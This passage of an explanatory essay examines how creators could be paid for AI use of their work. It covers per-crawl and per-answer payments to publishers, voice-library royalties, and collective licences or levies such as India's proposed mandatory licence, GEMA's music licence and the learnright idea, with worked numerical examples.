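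Other assumptions affect how widely the result applies. In the model, the platform charges one price for all photographs, and both photographers could sell their work before AI arrived. In the main version, customers get exactly the picture they want without effort. The displacement still occurs if prompting takes moderate effort, but customers return to the photographers if the effort is great enough.

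The main version gives each contributor an equal share of the AI payments, so a photographer can afford to stay even if her pictures add little to the AI model. If payments instead depend on how much each photographer improves the model's quality, someone who adds little may not earn enough to cover her costs once her sales have gone. Measuring contributions more accurately could therefore leave her worse off than an equal share would.

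## Retrieved articles and licensed voices: uses that can be logged

Some AI products use an identifiable work each time they answer a request, much as a station broadcasts a particular episode. A search assistant may fetch a newspaper's article and summarise it, and a speech generator may read a script in a named actor's voice. Companies can log both kinds of use, and some already pay for them.

### How an article gets into an answer

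Suppose someone asks an AI search service which roads are closed after a storm.

1. The service turns the question into one or more searches.
2. It looks through copies of pages that its crawler collected earlier, or fetches pages from the web at that moment, and finds perhaps 200 candidates.
3. It ranks them and gives the model passages from the best eight, together with the question.
4. The model writes an answer, using both the passages and what it learned in training.
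5. The service shows links to three or four pages, and may choose some of them after the model has finished writing.

The service can log a page at several of these steps, and the counts can differ widely. The table follows a hypothetical newspaper article for one month and shows, for each type of event, the payment per event that would earn the newspaper a total of $10.

| Event | Count | Rate that pays $10 |
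|---|---|---|
| The crawler fetches the article | 2 | $5 |
| The article appears among the search results | 10,000 | 0.1 cents |
| The model receives a passage from it | 2,000 | 0.5 cents |
| The answer links to it | 500 | 2 cents |

None of these events proves that the article affected the answer, because the model may receive a passage without using it. Paying for influence therefore still requires attribution, but attribution is much easier here than for training. If the model received eight passages, the company can remove one and recalculate how likely the model was to give the same answer, without retraining it. Even a Shapley calculation would need only 256 combinations of passages, which is feasible for a sample of answers.

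### Payment for each page fetched

The first event, the crawler's visit, is the easiest for a publisher to check because it happens on the publisher's own website. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, began testing a charge for these visits in July 2025. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes the process. A crawler can request a page, receive the price, and request the page again with an agreement to pay. It can also state the most it will pay in its first request. Once the price is agreed, Cloudflare delivers the page, logs the charge, bills the crawler's operator and pays the publisher. Crawlers sign their requests cryptographically so that nobody else can run up charges in their name.

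The minimum price is $0.001 a page (Rijo, 2026, *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*). A million fetches at that price would bring in $1,000, minus Cloudflare's undisclosed share. Cloudflare keeps the billing record, but the publisher can match every charge to a request in its own logs, while few actors can check their residuals as easily.

Fetches are a poor measure of use. In Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter*, Matthew Conroy points out that a crawler might fetch a page once and use it for thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and use it for none. More than half of the traffic from well-behaved crawlers goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl FAQ* confirms that crawlers pay full price for each repeat visit, so a crawler that skipped unchanged pages would pay publishers less.

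The price is also the same whatever the AI company does with the page. Unless other terms prevent it, a company could pay a tenth of a cent for a copy, use it in search results for months, and then add it to its training data. The charge would then work like the single fee for inclusion discussed earlier, at a very low rate.

Cloudflare's *AI Crawl Control* still listed the feature as a private beta in August 2026, and according to Rijo the company hasn't named any crawler that pays. Cloudflare has also begun experimenting with what it calls Pay Per Use. One partner, the search company Ceramic.ai, pays publishers when their pages appear in its search results. The Next Web (2026) describes Pay Per Use as payment when content shapes an AI answer, but Ceramic's payment is due earlier, at the stage in the second row of the table. Ceramic's publishers receive reports of the main queries that led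 to their pages, the snippets shown and their average ranking. These reports are a better measure of use than a crawl, but publishers have to rely on Ceramic's log because the search runs on Ceramic's computers.

### A standard way to state the price

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a website publish its terms in a file that crawlers can read. A group of publishers and technology companies launched it in September 2025 and released version 1.0 that December, according to Creative Commons' *Integrating Choices in Open Standards* (2025). A site can offer its pages free, ask for credit and a link, or charge for each crawl or each time a model uses the content in an answer (an "inference"). RSL Collective's *What is RSL* lists AI training among the uses the terms can cover.

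RSL has no rate of its own because each publisher sets its terms, and the RSL file doesn't count uses. A publisher that charges per crawl can record the visits on its own server, but if it charges per inference, only the AI company can see each one. The standard makes it easier to agree on a price, which matters for small sites that could never negotiate with an AI company individually, but it doesn't make usage any easier to verify.

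### Sharing the revenue from an answer

ProRata, a start-up with an AI search engine called Gist, comes closest to HitRecord's plan. It keeps half of the advertising revenue from its answers and divides the other half among the publishers whose content it used (Tobitt, 2025, *Prorata*). Publishers get nothing up front, and all have the same terms. By July 2025, almost 100 publishers had signed agreements covering more than 500 titles.

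ProRata divides the money by having a language model break each answer into claims and look for them in the publishers' articles. Suppose an answer earns 4 cents from advertising and contains ten claims, of which five match newspaper A, three match B and two match C. The publishers share half of that, 2 cents, so A gets 1 cent, B gets 0.6 and C gets 0.4. If A and B carried the same news agency report, ProRata would need another rule for the claims they share.

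The method measures resemblance, which is a poor guide to influence on a model's training. It should work better for retrieval, because the service gives the model a short list of articles, and news answers are mostly facts that software can match. ProRata shows readers each publisher's percentage beside the answer, and an online portal shows its partners how it uses their content. A publisher could therefore check whether the split looks reasonable, but would still need ProRata's accounts to confirm the revenue.

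The AI search company Perplexity announced a different revenue split in August 2025 for Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription. According to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025), publishers would receive 80 per cent of the revenue, or $4 per subscriber each month, divided according to the traffic their content attracts. Digiday reported that Perplexity opened the scheme with a pool of $42.5 million and would count visits by people, crawlers and AI agents. That pool equals the publishers' share of about 10.6 million monthly subscriptions. A publisher can count many of the visits to its own site, but to calculate its share it would also need the total for all publishers, which it cannot count.

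Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace lets publishers set the terms on which AI companies can retrieve their articles. In *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026), Microsoft promises publishers usage reports and payment for "delivered value", but gives no rate or formula. Microsoft designed the marketplace with publishers including the Associated Press and Condé Nast, which may know more about the terms than the public does.

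### What Google has paid

The most detailed reports of actual payments concern a Google pilot that pays websites for contributing to answers in its AI search features and its Gemini app. Rijo (2026), in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, summarises figures that The Information published in September. One publisher that joined early earns more than $1 million a year. Another that joined later had received $50,000 to $60,000, and several smaller sites had received less than $1,000 over several months. For several small and midsize sites, the payments were less than 0.1 per cent of their advertising revenue. Sites on niche subjects with loyal readers, such as anime and gaming, tended to earn more.

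Under Google's rules, a page earns money only if it contributes significantly while the model is writing. Google pays nothing for a page that it uses only to confirm a fact, or that it links to after the model has finished. This makes sense if the aim is to pay for what improved the answer, but publishers can see only the links, which don't show whether Google owes them anything.

*Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that participants see a monthly sum on Google's dashboard but not how it was calculated. Some told The Information that they had no idea how Google arrived at the amounts, which change from month to month. Television writers waiting for a streaming bonus similarly learn the result but not the figures behind it.

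Google replies that this is an early pilot to learn how best to reward high-quality content, and that the payments come on top of the traffic it already sends to websites. Critics quoted by Davies and Guaglione see the programme as a legal fig leaf, and several larger publishers have stayed out in the hope of a better offer. But in Digiday's *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?*, Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for websites, calls paying by value "the most complicated but by far the best model". Google could pay by value without keeping its formula secret.

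### Licensed voices

ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI-generated speech, runs a library where people can offer copies of their voices. The owner records samples and reads a text aloud to confirm that the voice is theirs. ElevenLabs then trains a copy and lists it under a name. When a customer uses that voice to turn a script into audio, the owner earns money based on the number of characters converted.

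Each use can be linked reliably to a payee because the customer's request must name a voice, and the library connects that voice to one account whose owner has already passed a check. ElevenLabs also has to measure the text to charge the customer, so it can use the same record to calculate both the bill and the owner's payment. Nobody has to estimate how much the owner's recordings contributed, because the parties have agreed to pay for the choice of voice. Residuals for digital replicas in Hollywood work for much the same reason.

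The payment is for generating the audio, not for playing it. If the rate were 3 cents per 1,000 characters, a novel of 500,000 characters would earn the voice's owner $15, and the publisher could sell a million copies of the audiobook without owing the owner anything more. Hollywood residuals, by contrast, are paid when a finished film or show is reused. A voice library could add a payment for each copy sold, but it would need sales figures from every customer.

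The owner also depends on ElevenLabs to count how much the voice is used. An owner who hears their voice in an online advertisement can ask why no payment appeared, but much of the audio will be in training videos and phone systems that they never hear. The payment goes only to the person whose voice the customer selected, not to the many others whose recordings trained the underlying speech model.

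### Answers that retrieve nothing

A model can often answer from its weights. If a student asks why the Roman Republic fell, the service may fetch nothing, in which case none of these schemes pays the historians whose books the model learned from. Retrieval helps most with recent or specialised facts, so paying for it mainly benefits news organisations and reference sites. Novelists, composers and camera operators rarely produce anything a service needs to fetch.

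ProRata's chief business officer, Annelies Jansen, told Tobitt that the company's system deals only with outputs and that people should treat training as a separate problem. Its founder, Bill Gross, told Caltech that creators should receive both a one-time fee for training and something like a royalty when their content appears in an answer.

An essay published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, suggests extending retrieval to creative work. A service asked for a paragraph in the style of Stephen King would fetch a representation of his writing, generate the paragraph from it and pay him. A customer who didn't want to pay for King could choose cheaper horror writing licensed in bulk. For fiction, this would link output to a creator as clearly as a voice library does, but only when the customer names an author. The essay acknowledges that the idea relies on naive assumptions about how it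 would work with millions of creators. A model that had already learned King's style in training could imitate it without fetching anything, so the company would have to prevent that or pay for it too.

### When retrieval costs money

A price per page gives an AI service a reason to retrieve less. If an answer earns 2 cents and the service fetches eight new pages at 0.1 cents each, it pays 0.8 cents, or 40 per cent of that revenue. Fetching three pages would cut the cost to 0.3 cents, and reusing stored copies would cut it to nothing. EMARKETER's *Usage-based deals could reshape AI content monetization models* warns that AI companies may favour the sources with the lowest rates and start a price war, or avoid the schemes, since no law requires them to take part.

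A publisher that charges therefore risks disappearing from the answers, as Search Engine Journal points out. Cloudflare lists the sites that charge so that crawlers can find content to buy, but a crawler could also use the list to avoid those sites. Google is a harder problem because it uses one crawler for both its search index and AI training, according to The Next Web. A site that blocks the crawler could also vanish from ordinary search results.

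Microsoft responds that good sources are worth paying for. In its own tests, premium content improved the responses of its Copilot assistant, so a service that cut back on retrieval to save money would have a worse product. This argument is convincing for today's news or the price of a flight, which a model can't know from training, but less so for facts that many free sites also carry.

Sharing a fixed percentage of all revenue largely removes a company's reason to retrieve fewer pages. Perplexity would owe publishers $4 of each Comet Plus subscription whether its software opened 3 pages or 300, and the number of visits would only determine how publishers divided the money. But if a company shares revenue only from answers that use retrieved pages, it can still save money by answering more questions from the model's weights.

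The organisation behind RSL, which is renaming itself the Internet Licensing Collective, has moved in this direction. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that the collective announced Yahoo as its first licensee in November 2026. Yahoo pays a single revenue-linked fee for its AI search engine, Scout, to use the work of all participating publishers, who are paid according to how Scout uses their content. The collective's co-founder, Doug Leeds, declined to disclose the fee but said the percentage rises with revenue so that new companies can afford to join.

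## Collective licences and levies: payment without counting every use

Songwriters, authors and performers already receive money for uses that nobody counts individually, through collective licences, levies on equipment and public funds for library loans. An Indian government committee and several scholars want creators to be paid for AI training in a similar way, so that nobody would have to trace each output back to the works it drew on.

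### Blanket licences

ASCAP and BMI license songs for the writers and publishers who join them. A radio station with a blanket licence can play anything in the society's catalogue as often as it likes, usually for a percentage of its revenue. In the mid-2010s, each society charged about 1.7 per cent. A station owes the same however many ASCAP songs it plays, so the number of plays affects only how ASCAP divides the money.

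ASCAP uses full records where they are cheap to obtain, such as the cue sheets that list the music in a television programme. Elsewhere it takes samples. Suppose a society monitors a tenth of all broadcasts and multiplies the results by ten. A song with 10,000 plays will turn up about 1,000 times, and the estimate will usually be within 6 per cent of the true figure. The writer of a song played once has a 10 per cent chance of being paid for ten plays and a 90 per cent chance of being paid nothing. The method is right on average, but it makes small payments very unpredictable.

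ASCAP also charges bars, shops and hotels that play recorded music, although nobody notes down the songs. It divides that money according to what was played on radio and television. This method is cheap, but it underpays singers whose records are popular in bars and rarely played on the radio.

SoundExchange collects royalties for recordings, not songs, from satellite and internet radio. Services report what they play, although the smallest broadcasters need to report only two weeks in each quarter. By law, half the money goes to the owner of the recording and 45 per cent to the featured artists. The remaining 5 per cent goes into funds for session musicians and backing singers. Performers therefore get a share even if a record company owns the recording.

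### Money that nobody can match

The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) collects some of the royalties that American streaming services owe for songs. The services log every stream by recording, so the MLC still has to find out who wrote the song and who owns it now. When the MLC began work in 2021, the services handed over about $424 million in royalties from earlier years that they hadn't matched to an owner. The MLC has since matched roughly 90 per cent of the royalties it processes.

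American law lets the Mechanical Licensing Collective hold unclaimed money for at least three years and then divide it among the owners it knows, according to their market share. If $10 million remained unclaimed and one publisher had 20 per cent of the market, that publisher would receive $2 million for songs that were mostly not its own. An AI fund with the same rule would move money from people it couldn't identify to companies that kept good records.

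### Levies and library loans

The United States put a levy on digital audio recorders in 1992 to compensate for home copying. *Consent and Compensation* (Pasquale and Sun, 2024) gives the rates as 2 per cent of a recorder's wholesale price, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $8, and 3 per cent for blank media. The law divides the money largely according to record sales and broadcasts, assuming that people copy the music they buy and hear.

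The levy soon missed most of the copying. It did not cover computers, and in 1999 an appeals court decided that it did not cover a portable MP3 player either. An AI levy that applied only to chatbot subscriptions could fail in the same way if companies moved their models into search engines and office software.

German law handles changes in technology better, because the levy on a type of device depends on how much people use it for copying. Collecting societies commission surveys to measure this use. A survey can help set the total, but few people remember which songs or articles they copied last year, so the societies need other data to divide it.

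Britain's Public Lending Right pays authors from a government fund when libraries lend their books. It uses loan records from a sample of libraries to estimate the number of loans nationwide, then divides the fund by that number. If the fund were £6 million and libraries made 50 million loans, each loan would earn 12 pence. No author can receive more than £6,600 a year, which leaves more for authors with fewer readers.

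Canada's Public Lending Right program checks whether a sample of library catalogues lists a book, rather than counting loans, so an author earns the same from a copy that nobody borrows as from one that is always out. This is close to paying for a work's inclusion in training data, except that anyone can search a library catalogue, while training data is often not public.

### India's mandatory licence

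The most detailed proposal for AI comes from a committee set up by the Indian department that oversees copyright. According to IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), the committee's December 2025 working paper rejected both the free exception that technology companies favoured and the voluntary licensing that creators favoured. AI companies would instead get a blanket licence to train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to. Copyright owners could not refuse but would have a right to royalties. Ikigai Law's *Exploring The DPIIT's Working Paper On Generative AI And Copyright* (2025) describes how the payments would work.

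1. The developer submits a form summarising the datasets it used for training.
2. Once it sells the AI system, it pays a percentage of the system's worldwide gross revenue each year to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training.
3. The collective divides the money between classes of work, such as text and music, according to how much of each the developer reported using.
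4. An organisation for each class divides its share among the works that owners have registered, either pro rata or according to some measure of value.

A government-appointed committee would set the percentage and revise it every three years. Its members would include representatives of the collective and of AI developers. Developers would also owe royalties for systems they had trained before the law changed.

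If a company earned $10 billion and the rate were 1 per cent, the collective would receive $100 million. If text made up 60 per cent of the training data reported on the form, the text organisation would get $60 million. Split equally among 3 million registered texts, that would be $20 each. The developer would not have to estimate anything about individual works.

The division of money between classes of work depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Suppose a company trains on a million books of half a megabyte each and a million songs of five megabytes each. Books and songs would each get half the money if it were divided by number of works, but songs would get 91 per cent if it were divided by file size. The developer would owe the same total either way, so it would have little reason to prefer one unit, but publishers and record companies would have strong reasons to disagree.

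Within each class, only owners who register get paid. If the owners of all 10 million texts in the example registered, each text would earn $6, but if the owners of only 1 million did, each registered text would earn $60. Because the form summarises datasets and may not list titles, the organisation might be unable to tell whether a registered novel was in those datasets. A novelist could then earn royalties from a model that had never trained on the novel. Someone who posted a much-copied essay but never heard of the scheme would get nothing.

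The lawyer Rahul Matthan, whose argument Takshashila (2026) summarises, expects much of the money to end up in a "black box" that most individual artists cannot claim from. He calls this a "legally sanctioned transfer of wealth" to established artists and their intermediaries. The plan handles some unclaimed money better than the MLC does. If no society represents a class of work, the collective holds its royalties for three years. If no society has formed by then, the money goes to a welfare fund for owners in that sector.

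The law professor Arul George Scaria also expects big music labels and publishers to benefit most. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation, in its *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, doubts that the organisations could verify authorship and remove duplicates across so many works. CCIA (2026), a trade association whose members include large American technology companies, adds that the scheme would reward quantity over quality, as any flat fee per work would.

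### Revenue, borders and the Delhi ruling

India's Copyright Act applies only within India, so a developer could avoid the licence by training elsewhere and still sell the finished system to Indians, the Cyril Shroff Centre argues. India could charge for selling AI in the country instead of for training there, but the payment would then look more like a tax than a copyright royalty.

CCIA says it already does. It objects that the royalty would depend on a developer's global revenue instead of its actual use of Indian works, and compares this to a digital services tax. The criticism has some merit. If the company with $10 billion in revenue earned $300 million of it in India, a 1 per cent royalty on global revenue would equal a third of its Indian revenue. If twenty countries adopted the same rule, the company would owe 20 per cent of its worldwide revenue. If each country charged only on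 sales made there, the charges would not overlap, but companies would have a reason to record their sales elsewhere.

The plan's legal basis weakened in July 2026, when the Delhi High Court refused to order an interim halt in the news agency ANI's lawsuit against OpenAI for training on its articles. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that Justice Amit Bansal provisionally found the training to be fair dealing, the Indian exception for purposes such as research. The judge also thought developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from many sources.

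Scaria questions whether a government should impose a copyright licence on something that may not infringe copyright. A radio station breaks the law if it plays a song without a licence, so a statutory licence gives it something for its money. If training is legal, an AI developer would be paying for permission it doesn't need. Scaria suggests calling the charge an AI tax and spending the revenue more widely.

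The court's finding is provisional and applies only to ANI's case. Indian legislators could still change the law, but there is little sign that they will soon. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had not prepared its second paper, which the government had promised by February. India's mandatory licence is therefore still a proposal, and its rate has not been set.

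### A levy that leaves the division for later

Pasquale and Sun propose a levy in the United States that would pay copyright owners whose works an AI company had used without a licence. An owner could remove a work from the company's data only after documenting that the system's outputs infringed the copyright, and would then give up any share of the levy.

Pasquale and Sun list several things a government could charge for, including the use of a dataset, the training of a model, the number of responses and paid subscriptions. Their main example is a charge of 5 per cent of revenue, which would be $500 million a year for a company with $10 billion. Another option is to base the charge on a company's costs. Pasquale and Sun reason that AI companies need expert staff, computing equipment and training data, so the data might be worth at least as much as either of the other two. If a company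 spent $4 billion on staff and $6 billion on equipment, its data would be worth at least $6 billion by that reasoning.

The second method is hard to defend as a measure of value. Bread needs both water and an oven, but the water isn't worth as much as the oven. What a buyer pays for an input depends partly on how scarce it is and who can withhold it. The comparison does show that AI companies could afford a substantial levy. Pasquale and Sun also want to reduce the levy for small companies, non-profits and companies that license much of their data.

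They leave the rules for paying out the money to later work. They mention equal shares within categories as the simplest approach, and expect owners of long or authoritative works to ask for more. This is a significant gap because the levy is meant to compensate creators, and its effect on each of them depends on those rules.

Pasquale and Sun cite the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben, who prefers a lump-sum levy focused on AI outputs that replace human work to one based on training. His levy resembles residuals understood as compensation for technological replacement. Like the proposed Tilly tax, it wouldn't require anyone to know what a model was trained on.

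### A right to refuse training

A "learnright" would give copyright holders an exclusive right to license their work for AI training, with payment set by bargaining. MIT Sloan traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Thomas Malone, one of its professors. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) developed it in detail in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, and Malone and Pasquale (2026) restated the case in July in *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright'*. The right would apply even if a court held that training was fair use under existing copyright law. According to the paper, the market would divide revenue fairly.

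The learnright paper may be too optimistic about individual creators. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar, argues that licensing for training cannot work on the necessary scale. Any one work contributes almost nothing to a huge training collection, so licences are worth negotiating only with companies that control large collections, and even those companies don't have enough material. He and Peter Yu estimate that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3.

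A developer can do without any one novel but not without all of them, so novelists would do much better by bargaining together. A learnright would therefore probably lead back to collective licences, but the collective could at least refuse to grant a licence, which authors could not do under the Indian plan.

### GEMA's licence for music

GEMA, which licenses music for songwriters and publishers in Germany, presented an AI licence in 2024. Under the licence, a company that sells AI-generated music would pay GEMA 30 per cent of its net income from the service, with a minimum fee. GEMA also wants a payment when people use the generated music later, for example on a streaming service or as background music in a shop.

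The payment for later use is closer to a Hollywood residual than most AI proposals are. Unlike ElevenLabs' payments to voice owners, it would also cover the use of the finished work. To collect it, someone would have to recognise a track as AI-generated and preferably know which company's model produced it. A watermark, a hidden signal that identifies the source, could help if the company adds one and nobody removes it.

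A songwriter's income would still depend on how GEMA divided the fees. GEMA's 30 per cent rate is far higher than the other rates here, but it applies to a narrower business. If a music generator earned $100 million and all of it counted as net income, GEMA would collect $30 million. The generator's output competes directly with songs by GEMA's members, so they have a stronger claim to a large share of its revenue than of a general chatbot's.

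GEMA also gained some leverage in November 2025, when a Munich court ruled for it against OpenAI over song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. The case concerned lyrics recognisable in outputs, so it did not show how to value songs that a model had learned from but did not reproduce.

| Proposal | What the AI company pays | How the money is divided | Can an owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
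| India's committee | A percentage of worldwide revenue | By class of work, then among registered works | No |
| Pasquale and Sun | A levy, for example 5% of revenue | Left open | Only after showing infringement |
| Learnright | A negotiated price | By contract | Yes |
| GEMA | 30% of net income, plus payment for later use | By the society's rules | The society negotiates for its members |

### The European Parliament's position

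The European Parliament took a more cautious position in a resolution on 10 March 2026. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, Parliament asked the European Commission to make voluntary collective licensing easier and to propose full transparency duties for AI companies. If a company failed to meet those duties, a court would presume it had infringed copyright unless the company showed otherwise. The EU's intellectual property office would keep track of copyright owners who had opted out.

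The presumption would address verification more directly than a levy does. A company would have to prove that it hadn't used a novelist's book, instead of the novelist having to prove that it had. India's committee proposed something similar for disputes over unpaid royalties. However, the resolution doesn't bind the Commission, and a voluntary licence pays only if both sides agree to it.

The European Parliament had received different advice from a study it commissioned, *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), which compares licensing systems and includes their administrative costs in its model. PYMNTS, a payments news site, describes a report with the same approach, apparently this study, that recommends "a statutory license with a modest royalty", just high enough to keep people creating new work. On that view, the royalty should depend little on what past works contributed to a model.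 To set it, a government would need to know how many people stop writing or composing because of AI, which is difficult to measure but doesn't require tracing any outputs.

### Ten dollars a work

One per cent of $10 billion in revenue, divided equally among 10 million works, is $10 a work before costs. A society that kept a tenth for administration, roughly what ASCAP needs, would pay $9. Finding the owners could cost far more, as the Anthropic settlement's estimated $34 for each claimed book suggests.

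Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley and one of the best-known critics of such schemes, predicted before most of the current proposals appeared that individual payments would be "very modest" and unlikely to give authors and artists much financial support. Pasquale and Sun quote the passage from her article *Fair Use Defenses in Disruptive Technology Cases*. The Cyril Shroff Centre makes the same criticism of India's plan.

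Pasquale and Sun reply that a single levy of $5 million on OpenAI, shared among the nearly 200,000 books in a collection called Books3, would pay $25 a book. A levy of $50 million on Microsoft would pay $250 a book and cost less than a thousandth of the company's 2023 profit. A government could also charge many companies every year.

The amounts are higher mainly because Pasquale and Sun divide the money among so few works. At 5 per cent, the company with $10 billion in revenue would pay $2,500 a year for each of 200,000 books, but $50 for each of 10 million works and 50 cents for each of a billion. Models train on billions of web pages, and the people who wrote them could ask why a levy should pay only for books. If twenty companies with the same revenue each paid 1 per cent, the payment for each of 10 million works would rise from $10 to $200. Most authors would welcome that, but few could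 live on it unless they had written a great many works.

Pasquale and Sun's second reply doesn't depend on the size of the payments. They argue that AI companies shouldn't keep everything they gain from other people's work, even if no fair way of sharing the money exists. This supports taking the money but is less help in deciding who should receive it. Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025), a comment from a European think tank, criticises the Indian plan for paying only copyright holders when AI affects many other people. Scaria's AI tax would meet that criticism.

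Hollywood actors have a similar complaint, because the studio usually owns the copyright in a film. A levy paid to copyright owners would go to the studio, and the actors and writers would have to bargain for a share. A law can avoid this by setting the performers' share directly, as the law governing SoundExchange's royalties does.

### Who would join, and what it would cost them

Supporters of collective licences stress how much negotiation the licences avoid. The International Center for Law & Economics sees significant hurdles in the idea but accepts that pooling rights would lower transaction costs. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris (2025), in *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI*, and Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, argue for such licences. Gervais and Finlay consider collecting societies "uniquely equipped" to help creators earn money while courts are still deciding how copyright applies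 to AI. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licences, hosts their paper. Smith (2025), in *Licensing of Text for Generative AI*, thinks the field is too young for a single standard and would let publishers and AI companies experiment with private deals first.

Private deals can exclude small AI companies, which may be unable to pay what Google pays. A blog post, *ASCAP for AI*, proposes a society that would charge large developers by the number of queries and large users by their total revenue. If Microsoft put an OpenAI model in its Bing search engine, OpenAI would pay for the queries and Microsoft would pay on its revenue. Research and start-ups below certain limits would be exempt. The society would pay creators according to which works were in the training data. Platforms such as Facebook would have to pass at least 60 per cent of the money to the users who had posted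 the work.

Sag argues that an ASCAP for language models would fail because current technology cannot reliably trace the works involved. This is a strong objection to any scheme that pays according to each work's influence, since existing estimates of influence are so noisy. It is a weaker objection to paying a flat amount for inclusion, which requires only an audit of the developer's files, as *ASCAP for AI* suggests.

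### Sampling AI outputs

ASCAP can estimate a song's plays from a sample because each broadcast contains a song that a person or a computer can name. Most AI-generated texts and pictures do not contain any particular earlier work, so an auditor could not estimate a work's use from a random sample of them, however large.

A sample of outputs could still show what people use AI for. If 8 per cent of outputs were stories and 2 per cent were recipes, a society could put four times as much money into a pool for fiction writers as into one for cookery writers. This would reflect customers' use better than the Indian plan, which divides money according to the amount of training material. The method would still be rough, because a story written by a model also depends on the letters, histories and news reports in its training data.

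Dividing the fiction pool among novelists would require either attribution or a stand-in for it. Sales and library loans are the obvious candidates, because publishers and libraries already record them and authors can check at least some of the figures. But they measure what people chose to read, and a novel that sold 100,000 copies may have contributed no more to a model than one that sold 500. People who publish free online would have no sales. A cap like the one on Britain's library payments would spread the money more widely, but it wouldn't make sales or loans a better measure of what the model used.

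If an AI company or a levy provided a lump sum for films, the Hollywood unions could divide it in proportion to the residuals each member had earned over the past few years. ASCAP does something similar when it uses radio plays to divide the money from bars. The unions already have the names, the addresses and the agreed splits for shared credits. Most of the money would go to people whose work is still shown often, and camera operators would need a separate arrangement because they don't receive residuals individually.
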